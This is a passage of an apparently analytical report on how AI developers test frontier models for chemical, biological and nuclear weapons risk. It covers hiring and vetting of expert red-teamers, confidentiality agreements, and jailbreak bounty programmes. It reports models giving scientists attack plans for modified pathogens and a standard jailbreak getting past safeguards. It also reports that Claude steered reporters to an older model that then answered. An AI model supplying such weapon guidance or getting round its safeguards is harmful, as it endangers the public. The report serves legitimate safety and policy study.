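SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 came close to the second course. Besides running the fixed tests, SecureBio had three of its own scientists, all with doctorates, question the model for about 22 hours in total. GPT-5.5 had refused none of the VCT questions, but it often refused the scientists' questions about their own fields, which suggests that VCT does not cover the subjects on which OpenAI had trained the model to refuse. The scientists also noticed that some refusals still contained useful parts of an answer. A test that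 records only right, wrong or refused would not have shown this. Few people saw the answers because only three did the questioning.

### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can judge this kind of testing only from what the developer publishes. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In one trial, Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic didn't say in the report whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but publishing the scale's range wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

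McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They ask developers to state how many questions a test has, how they scored it, which safeguards were on, how people did on the same test, and what result would have changed their conclusion. None of this reveals dangerous facts, but they also ask for a sample question with the model's response, which could. Where a detail is too sensitive to print, they recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Readers would still have to trust that body, but it has less to gain from a reassuring result than the company selling the model.

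## Hiring weapons and biology experts through online marketplaces: Handshake and Mercor

A developer that wants its strongest model tested on weapons has to hire people who understand nerve agents or viruses. In 2026 two vendors, Handshake and Mercor, advertised for such people on ordinary job pages. Handshake runs a careers site for students and graduates, and since 2025 it has also sold evaluations and training data to AI developers. Mercor is a startup that recruits contractors for AI developers. Both wanted people with rare and sensitive knowledge, but neither mentioned a background check in its advertisement.

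### What the advertisements offered

Handshake's *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE* (2026), posted on 29 May, offered $65 to $158 an hour for a full-time job in Seattle. A copy on the jobs site Built In lists the job as in-office. Applicants needed graduate-level education or equivalent experience in a field such as virology, radiochemistry or munitions. The posting listed an active or past security clearance under "Nice to Have", along with familiarity with the programming language Python.

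The new recruits would write technically grounded attacks, including some that draw out dangerous information over several turns, and score the answers. They would also record what each answer got right and wrong, and whether it went beyond the open literature. Developers need this information, but a thief would want the expert ratings and corrections more than any other part of the attack data. Handshake told applicants that the goal was not to generate harmful content and that the work followed "operational security protocols", which it understandably did not describe.

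Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* listing offered $65 to $70 an hour for 15 to 25 hours a week of fully remote work, starting immediately. The biologists would write expert-level prompts and grade the model's answers, including how it handled sensitive content. Mercor accepted applicants who were still working on their PhDs, so a first-year doctoral student could apply. It also required "sound judgment around biosecurity", which is hard to assess from a CV.

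Mercor paid up to $280 for each successful referral, about four hours' wages, with no limit on the number of referrals. Referrals can improve security if people recommend colleagues they have worked with for years, but a flat fee rewards people for suggesting as many names as possible. Mercor and anyone who gets into its records can also see from the referrals which specialists know each other.

Mercor offered $70 to $84 an hour in a broader advertisement, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, for work on subjects including fraud, misinformation and biosecurity. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and five years' experience, and could apply from the United States or 39 European countries. The biologists earned less, although they had to meet a higher academic requirement. Neither rate suggests that Mercor was paying extra for people it could trust with dangerous material. Handshake's top rate was more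 than twice Mercor's top rate for biologists, but Handshake's range is too wide to show what a typical weapons specialist would earn.

Mercor also told applicants in both advertisements that the work would not involve "access to confidential or proprietary information" from any employer, client or institution. This is probably standard wording meant to stop contractors from using another employer's secrets. But a biologist who took it literally could conclude that nothing on the project was secret, even though they may be grading an unreleased model's answers about viruses.

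### What the vendors say about screening

The companies may have made later checks that the advertisements don't mention. Both describe their screening on help pages, but neither specifies there which checks apply to the weapons or biology jobs.

Handshake screens workers on projects where the customer requires it. Handshake AI's *Background Check FAQs* says the check can cover identity, criminal history, past jobs and degrees, that it typically takes up to seven days, and that workers "may still work on the project in the meantime". But Handshake AI's *Understanding the Background Check Process* says workers must complete the check before they begin, though they can continue onboarding while they wait for the result. Perhaps "complete" means only submitting the form.

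If Handshake let people start early on a weapons project, someone could read a week of answers before the company learned of a conviction. A worker who gets a bad result then has at least seven more days to dispute it, and Handshake doesn't say whether they lose access during that time. Starting early is reasonable for labelling holiday photographs, but for weapons work a week's delay is a small drawback compared with the risk. The help pages are written for Handshake's "fellows", its project workers, so the company may apply stricter rules to the full-time CBRNE job.

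Mercor's *ID Verification* describes how an outside company, Persona, checks a worker's identity using a government document and a short selfie video. The check usually takes a few moments, and workers repeat it for most new offers. Mercor lists criminal records, watchlists for terrorism and money laundering, and a search for damaging news coverage as parts of a separate background check. Most of these checks take five to seven business days. Mercor says its providers do them before a worker joins a project, which is safer than letting people work while they wait.

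Mercor's policy seems to be written mainly for financial clients. The offences that may disqualify someone include embezzlement and insider trading, and the policy mentions sanctions lists only for finance and legal roles. A cleared check stays valid for five years, during which a doctoral student's job, finances and country of residence could all change. Mercor may automatically cancel a contract if the background check fails before onboarding, but not once onboarding has begun.

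Handshake says it pays more than 30,000 people a month and supplies all the leading AI developers. It couldn't investigate all of those people in depth, but it could investigate the much smaller number who write about weapons that way.

Screening also creates sensitive records about the workers. After a data breach at Mercor, plaintiffs alleged that the company had collected applicants' background checks and shared them with partners, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

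### Why Amazon used specialist firms

Amazon instead hired organisations that already worked on weapons risks to test its Nova models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). Deloitte, which had absorbed the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, tested the models on biology. Nemesys Insights tested them on radiological and nuclear subjects, and the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University tested them on chemistry. A fourth partner, the company ActiveFence, covered hate speech, extremism and other general subjects.

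ActiveFence wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Deloitte used a set of 30 questions, judged the answers for accuracy and usefulness to someone seeking to do harm, then investigated those that seemed concerning. Nemesys first gave two teams, eight experts in all, six hours to develop plans for two scenarios involving dangerous nuclear or radioactive material. It then ran question-and-answer tests and uplift studies. The Gomes Group used lists of 39 hazardous chemicals and 362 common ones, and automated much of its testing.

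So Amazon needed thousands of prompts on general subjects but only a few people for the most sensitive human exercises. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the figure invented earlier, the risk for eight people is about 0.8%. The Gomes Group's automation also meant that fewer people had to handle questions and answers, although somebody still had to design the tests and keep the results.

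A specialist firm can also watch its people more closely than a marketplace can. A manager may notice that an employee has become secretive or angry, and the firm has a reputation and future contracts to lose. Amazon said it chose its partners for their standing in the industry, their red-teaming work for other AI developers and their contributions to standards. Those are reasons to trust the partners' expertise, but Amazon's account doesn't explain how they vetted individuals, and a university group may include the same doctoral students who could apply to Mercor. A break-in at a firm that has worked for several developers could also expose material from more than one of them.

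A developer can combine the two approaches. In the Anthropic trial described earlier, participants from Mercor and SepalAI drafted the weapon plans and Deloitte graded them, so the sensitive grades stayed with a specialist firm. Some developers also employ weapons specialists directly.

### What vetting can detect

Identity checks catch people who apply under someone else's name. AI companies get such applicants too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Remote contractors may be easier to impersonate because their colleagues never meet them. Handshake AI's *Identity verification and account authenticity* requires the verified account holder to do all the work, but an identity check at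 the start can't show who is doing the work a month later.

Sanctions lists and watchlists contain people a government has already identified, so a new recruit to a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service will usually pass screening. Degree and employment checks expose fake virologists, but the real virologists who pass them have knowledge that could be misused.

Criminal records show past convictions, and a 25-year-old doctoral student has had few years in which to be convicted of anything. Suppose a project uses 100 contractors and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, so the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%. If a criminal records check cut each person's risk by a fifth, that chance would fall to about 7.7%. Halving the number of contractors without any check would lower it to about 4.9%. These figures are also invented, but they show why a developer should first work out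 how many people it needs.

References can reveal dishonesty or a grudge that no database contains. They work best when the checker also speaks to former colleagues the applicant did not choose. Neither vendor mentions references on its screening pages.

In the United States, people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must pass a security risk assessment. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records for legal grounds to refuse them access, but it does not judge whether a person with a clean record is honest. The assessment governs access to physical samples in registered laboratories, so a freelancer doesn't need one to write questions about a virus, and a marketplace can't simply order one. A vendor could ask whether an applicant already has this approval from a laboratory job.

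A security clearance investigation can reveal debts or divided loyalties that a criminal records check would miss. Depending on the level, investigators look at finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past conduct, and may interview the applicant and people who know them. But governments grant clearances for official work with sensitive information, so a vendor can't get one for a freelancer just because the freelancer tests a commercial model. The vendor has to find people who already hold one. Handshake also accepted past clearances, which may be years out of date. Some specialists with clearances also know classified facts that they can't legally type into a vendor's platform.

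Thorough vetting also turns away honest people. If ten of 10,000 applicants intend to steal material, and investigators catch eight of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other applicants, they will flag about 508 people, 500 of them innocent. A government agency with a long queue of applicants can accept that, but a vendor looking for one of the few available experts on a pathogen may not be able to.

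Continuous reliability programmes monitor workers for changes after they are hired. The US Energy Department runs one for certain nuclear jobs, with yearly reviews, medical and psychological assessments, random drug and alcohol tests, and reports from supervisors. Such a programme can catch a new addiction or a breakdown that an initial check could not predict. It depends on people seeing each other regularly and on workers trusting that a report won't automatically end their careers. Neither condition is likely to hold for a contractor who works from home for a few weeks.

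The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show the limits of a one-time background check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent them, though he died before any trial. An expert panel later found that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance. The people who granted him access had not put the warning signs together.

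The approximate times and exclusions below explain why vendors rely on the quicker checks.

| Check | Usual time | Who it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Minutes to one business day | People without acceptable documents |
| Criminal records and watchlists | About a week, longer in some countries | People with certain convictions or a confirmed match on a list |
| References | Days, depending on the referees | People with nobody suitable to vouch for them |
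| US security risk assessment for pathogens | Usually weeks | People with serious convictions or certain other legal bars, and nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who are not US permanent residents |
| US security clearance | Months, often more than half a year for Top Secret | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions, and applicants with unresolved concerns |
| UK security clearance | About a month for Security Check, three months or more for Developed Vetting | Often people without enough UK residence, typically five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting |
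| Continuous reliability programme | As long as the person has the job | People whose health, conduct or drug use raises serious concerns |

US clearances may become faster. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that claim by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, but an official there described "trying to use AI" for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. That sounds like it would speed up parts of a case, not let an applicant get a clearance within hours.

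### Foreign nationals

Mercor said it could not support applicants on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers or on the work extension for foreign science and technology graduates. These limits probably come from immigration rules, since both schemes tie a worker to an approved employer and Mercor was hiring independent contractors. They are not a security measure, and Mercor was willing to take European red-teamers for its broader project.

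Export law creates a separate problem because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a model's answer can sometimes contain controlled information, so a CBRN test could release it to whoever runs the test. Nobody can know in advance which answers will contain it. The article recommends logging what people ask internal models and what the models answer. The log would help trace a violation, but on a weapons project it would also contain all the attack data.

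For some transfers of military technical data, the rules let companies consider a foreigner's travel, business ties and contacts with particular countries rather than rejecting them for their nationality. Chinese nationals face tighter limits because the government has a policy of refusing licences to share such data with them. According to Just Security, this would probably keep them out of some CBRN tests, but not all work with the model.

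Just Security recommends vetting people more closely the more access they have. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People running CBRN tests would face a closer look at their foreign ties, and those who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would get the strictest scrutiny. By that reasoning, an outside tester who receives a version of the model without refusals needs far more than a week-long criminal records check. The developer has already removed the safeguards for them, so they belong in or near the strictest group.

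California law complicates deeper background checks. An employer that buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a suspected agent what investigators had found. The same rule also protects honest applicants from losing work over false accusations they never see. Handshake is based in California and asks every contributor it screens to acknowledge the state's disclosure.

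A developer that needs experts in both AI and virology would lose many good candidates if it excluded all foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The estimate does not cover virologists.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

President Trump opened another route on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and "assisting with personnel vetting".

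An intelligence agency can check an applicant against information that no private screening company has, and could give the developer a recommendation without revealing its sources. According to Just Security, this could also ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. But the memorandum does not require any agency to vet anyone, and it neither sets a standard for the checks nor mentions vendors' freelancers. The partnerships are meant to protect American AI technology, which is only partly the same goal as stopping a biologist from keeping a dangerous answer.

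A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Companies may now hesitate to give the government a list of foreign staff for vetting, since officials could use it to restrict those employees.

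The 120 days ended on 3 October. The agencies do not appear to have announced any help with vetting for AI companies, though they could be giving it quietly. Later that month, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported on an alleged attempt to make a recording at OpenAI. Researchers cited the alleged attempt as a reason to tighten limits on employees' access to sensitive information.

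By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were strengthening their own security. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles in parts of its offices. Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and it told the newspaper that it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. Turnstiles can't protect material that a contractor reads at home. A developer would have to write the other measures into its contract with the vendor to cover marketplace workers, and check that the vendor carries them out.

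## Scientists and bounty hunters bound by confidentiality agreements

Outside specialists who test AI models often sign confidentiality agreements, which limit what they can tell others about the work. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) gives a rare view of what these agreements can keep from the public. Scientists, some of whom had tested models for AI companies, gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological weapons.

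An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a model before release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the model gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen, including ways to raise the death toll and avoid arrest. He said it was answering "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name in case it inspired someone. He declined to name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

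Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini but held back others he considered too dangerous. A scientist in the Midwest shared a long answer from a Google product about making a virus, but asked to remain anonymous because he feared professional reprisals. People may keep quiet to protect their careers even when no contract requires it.

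### What the companies said

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She added that Anthropic makes its models so cautious about biology that they refuse some harmless questions. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations harmless and the information public, but that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions.

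The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could follow a chatbot's instructions for making a virus, but he also worried about experienced people.

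Relman complained of an attention hazard, because the model had raised possibilities he hadn't considered. The companies are right that public information usually gives little uplift, but this doesn't fully answer his complaint. The experts' comments suggest that the danger comes mainly from people who already have laboratory skills. Readers can't settle the argument because the newspaper sensibly withheld many of the details.

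### Whom the agreement protects

Relman had a good reason to withhold the pathogen's name, since it could help an attacker whichever company made the model. Whether to keep the company's name secret is a harder question. While the model still gives dangerous answers, naming the company tells attackers which product to use. Once the company has fixed the problem, naming it mostly causes embarrassment. Relman thought the fix was inadequate, which strengthens the case for secrecy but also gives the public more reason to know.

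The agreement leaves that decision to the company, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. It can release a model that its own tester considers unsafe, and the tester can't raise an objection that anyone could check. Customers and regulators learn only that an unnamed company's model failed.

Companies have legitimate reasons to ask for confidentiality. A tester sees an unreleased product that competitors would like to know about and, without an agreement, might publish a jailbreak while it still works. But a contract deters only people who fear a lawsuit. Someone who takes the job to steal material will sign anyway, and suing them afterwards won't get the material back. The contract also does little for physical security. Relman, for example, read the attack plan on a laptop in his home office.

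The same scientist can often find similar material in a public product. The newspaper's staff used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about that threat, Claude refused but suggested continuing with an older version, which gave them details. Sanderford said Anthropic had designed Claude to suggest older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

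Disclosure does the most good when it reaches someone who can act on it. A tester who believes a company has ignored a serious warning could take the transcripts to a government institute that tests AI models, where staff could examine them in private. Companies could name such an institute in their contracts and promise not to sue testers who go to it. Publicity can put more pressure on a company, and Esvelt hopes it will, but he and other scientists also worry that news reports could give attackers ideas.

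Companies can choose to disclose such matters themselves. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped scientists from using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. It deserves some credit for reporting cases this uncertain, but it also decided which cases to report and how to describe them.

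### OpenAI's approach to access

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that red-teaming can create information hazards, such as a little-known jailbreak that could help malicious users if it leaked. They recommend controlling information, "stringent access protocols" and responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the developer about a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it. They don't explain how strict the protocols should be or who should enforce them.

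They are more specific about which version of a model testers should use. They describe four options:

- an early model without safeguards
- a model with partial safeguards, such as training to refuse
- a model before release with its full safeguards, including filters around it
- the product that the public uses

Testing an early model can reveal what the developer has to guard against, although the model may be awkward to use and less capable than the finished one. Only the public product shows how all the defences work together, including monitoring and banning users. By then, though, anyone else can look for the same flaws.

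A developer can reserve the version of the model without safeguards for the few people who measure what information the model can produce, since testers who look for weaknesses in the finished safeguards don't need that version.

OpenAI's testers commonly record each prompt with the model's answer, rate the risk and explain the rating. OpenAI uses some of the prompts to build automated tests for later models. Fewer people then have to write new attacks, but OpenAI has to protect the old prompts for as long as it uses the tests.

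Ahmad and colleagues also argue that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This benefit is smaller if testers can't publicly disagree with the company. OpenAI could publish a summary that the testers consider too reassuring, and readers wouldn't know that they disagreed. Letting testers publish a short statement of their overall opinion, after a check for dangerous details, would preserve more of their independence.

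### Deciding what to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out its member companies' early thinking on who should see the results of biological tests. The first tier contains information for the public, such as the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's weaknesses. The second tier contains full threat models and detailed methods for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and important vendors. The third tier contains specific vulnerabilities, private datasets and training data, which the Forum would limit to the developer and others who need them to manage the risk.

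A bad result can move information into a more restricted tier. The Forum generally favours naming the models tested, especially if they are already public, because outside security experts can then help. It makes an exception for a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. Details of a vulnerability can go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

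Relman's tests took place in the summer of 2025, so a 12-month period would have ended in the summer of 2026. But the Forum's guidance doesn't override his contract, and only the company can release him from it. A company that agrees with the guidance could put an end date in its confidentiality agreements.

The Forum also reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These claims involve less sensitive information, and outsiders need the evidence to check them. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense for security, but the public would get the most evidence about the safest models.

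*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) proposes a step-by-step way to decide what to release. It was written for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND, and has not yet been peer reviewed. Researchers answer ten questions before a project begins and, if the centre approves it, another 16 within eight weeks. The questions cover who could misuse the findings, how likely that is, how much damage it could do, and what benefits the world would lose if the findings stayed secret.

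The researchers then score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and look up the two scores on a grid, which gives one of four recommendations:

- continue without restrictions
- publish, but leave out hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive data
- share the results only with selected people who need them
- do not do the research

For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 leads to publication without the hazardous parts. The grid is only a starting point, and the centre's leaders also consider the benefits before deciding. They can ask a panel that includes outside experts for advice, but don't have to follow it.

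Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works poorly for unlikely disasters, because it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score. For an attack that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at a 0.01% chance and 10,000 at 1%. They recommend calculating the expected harm of such events directly. A red-teamer's worst findings about pathogens will usually concern unlikely disasters, so the grid is least reliable for the findings an AI company most needs to assess.

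Researchers also repeat the whole questionnaire at the end of the project to catch hazards that nobody expected. This would suit red-teaming well, since a model may produce something neither the tester nor the company had planned for, as it did with Relman. One expert whom the RAND team consulted warned that information is very hard to control after it is shared with a government, even on a need-to-know basis. So a tester who takes a complaint to a government institute also creates some risk, though much less than one who publishes the transcript.

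### How a jailbreak bounty works

AI companies also offer bounties, which pay outsiders for finding a flaw rather than for their time. Software companies have done this for years. In the AI version, a company offers a large prize for a universal jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards on weapons.

An applicant typically submits their name, affiliation and experience. The company chooses from the applicants, also invites people it already trusts, and has everyone sign a confidentiality agreement. It then gives them access to the protected model and a short list of questions that the model should refuse. The testers look for one method that gets detailed answers to all the questions. If someone reports success, the company reviews the answers and decides how much to pay.

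Because the list is fixed, very few people have to write questions about weapons. Specialists write perhaps ten, and everyone else tries to get past the safeguards, so a good bounty hunter needs no knowledge of biology. The list is also fairly easy to replace if it leaks.

The company needs something to grade the answers against, and Anthropic uses rubrics that list points a detailed answer should contain. A rubric for a weapons question is close to an answer key, so it is probably the most dangerous material in the programme, and bounty hunters don't need to see it.

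A successful bounty hunter still has a working jailbreak and the answers it produced. The prize gives them a reason to report the jailbreak quickly, but they could also sell it to someone else.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, consists of separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them largely on examples written by AI.

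*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post on the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

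Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best attempt succeeded on six. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to its own setup mistake, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The filter also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic developed a better version.

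Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close.

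Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour worked across all participants, less than the $20 an hour it had paid its Upwork freelancers in 2022. A bounty is cheap for the company because most entrants earn nothing. It is also a poor way to support people who find the material distressing, since they have no wages or regular contact with a manager.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. But real attackers can take longer than a week.

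The grader created a small hazard. It compared each answer with one from an unprotected model, so a participant whose answer passed learned that the safeguards had not removed much from it. That information is far less useful than an expert's opinion that the answer is correct, but it is more than a participant could learn from the answer alone. Anthropic could reduce the risk by grading only complete submissions and giving no feedback on individual questions.

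Anthropic also published the winners' names and thanked them. The winners may well have wanted the credit, which helps people find work in security, but anyone looking for a skilled jailbreaker could also use the names to find one. That risk was probably acceptable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the demonstration, but it would be greater with the much stronger models of 2026.

### Whether a partial jailbreak should count

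Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the first bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. But an expert stuck on one step may need only one answer, and several of the scientists who spoke to the New York Times worried most about experts.

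Anthropic's later bounties partly addressed this objection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes programmes with eight questions, in which payment rose with the number of questions a participant got the model to answer, up to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as an unprotected model's answer.

The researchers also couldn't assume that everyone with access was looking for jailbreaks. When they counted attacks, they left out users if the filter had refused 5% or less of their requests, since these people might have been using the model for something else. Free access to a strong model is valuable in itself, so a company running a bounty should monitor participants' accounts and close those not being used for the programme.

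In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for attacks on another unreleased system. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company began with people from the previous year's programme. People who have already taken part without leaking anything are safer than strangers, although they could still leak something from the next project.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

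OpenAI began with a bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Applications opened on 17 July and testing began on 29 July (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one jailbreak that worked on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks. It offered the same prizes for GPT-5, with testing from 16 September (OpenAI, 2025).

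OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five but kept the $25,000 prize. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize to $50,000 for both models.

| Programme | Subject | Questions | Top prize |
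|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited testers, 2024 | CBRN | 10 | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, February 2025 | Chemical weapons | 8 | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Biology and chemistry | 10 | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, permanent programme, terms of March 2026 | Biology | Not stated | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Biology | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
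| OpenAI, permanent programme, July 2026 | Biology | Not stated | $50,000 |

Using five questions instead of ten means fewer can leak, but success is then weaker evidence that a jailbreak is universal. A jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would succeed on all five about 33% of the time and on all ten about 11% of the time. OpenAI would then need to test a winning method on more questions to find out how universal it was. Its own staff could do this without showing those questions to anyone outside.

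OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, at a salary of $158,400 to $320,000. The specialist reviews applications, manages the challenge questions and makes the final assessment of biological risk before OpenAI pays an award. An employee who understands weapons therefore judges the most dangerous results, even when the bounty hunters' expertise is in jailbreaks.

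### What bounty hunters may say afterwards

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including the questions, the safeguards, the models tested and the names of other participants. They can't reveal a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's agreements for its 2025 bounties and for GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant who thinks OpenAI has wrongly dismissed a report can't publish the report or the emails about it.

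There is a good argument for keeping a jailbreak secret after the company has fixed it, because it may still work on an older version or on another company's model, and attackers could try to adapt it. But other developers need to know about such flaws to protect their own products. The Forum's tiers would allow a company to share a fixed vulnerability more widely, while Anthropic's terms leave that choice entirely to Anthropic. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to tell other developers privately as soon as the fix is ready, and let the finder publish a general account later.

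Under these terms, Anthropic can store, share or publish everything participants submit, with no time limit, and participants have no right to have their submissions deleted. Keeping old attacks lets Anthropic test whether an old weakness has returned in a new model. But the collection grows with every bounty, and anyone who broke into it could try years of successful attacks against models that still have the same flaws.

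## Nuclear testing by cleared government staff: Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so it gave the model to the US government and let staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) ask the questions. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The government controls who may see nuclear weapons secrets, so a company can't choose which scientists see them and have them sign a confidentiality agreement, as it can with its dangerous biology material.

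### Why a company can't do this with contractors

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is secret until an official releases it, whereas information in most other fields becomes secret only after an official classifies it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

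People often call such information "born classified". An encyclopedia article, also titled *Restricted Data*, explains that on this interpretation the law applies even if no government agency created the information. A physicist who worked out a real weapon design at home would have restricted data, and an AI model might also produce it. The courts have never settled how broadly the law applies. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who said he had used unclassified sources. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

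Red-teaming a model on nuclear weapons is difficult because the people who can judge its answers can't share their judgment. Suppose a contractor got Claude to describe part of a weapon and asked a retired weapons designer whether the description was right. Saying yes would confirm a classified fact, which could be a crime. A physicist who never worked for the government could answer freely but wouldn't know what the real designs look like.

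Contractors can still test what a model does with public information, as Nemesys Insights did for Amazon, but they can't compare its answers with classified information.

### Moving the model instead of the secrets

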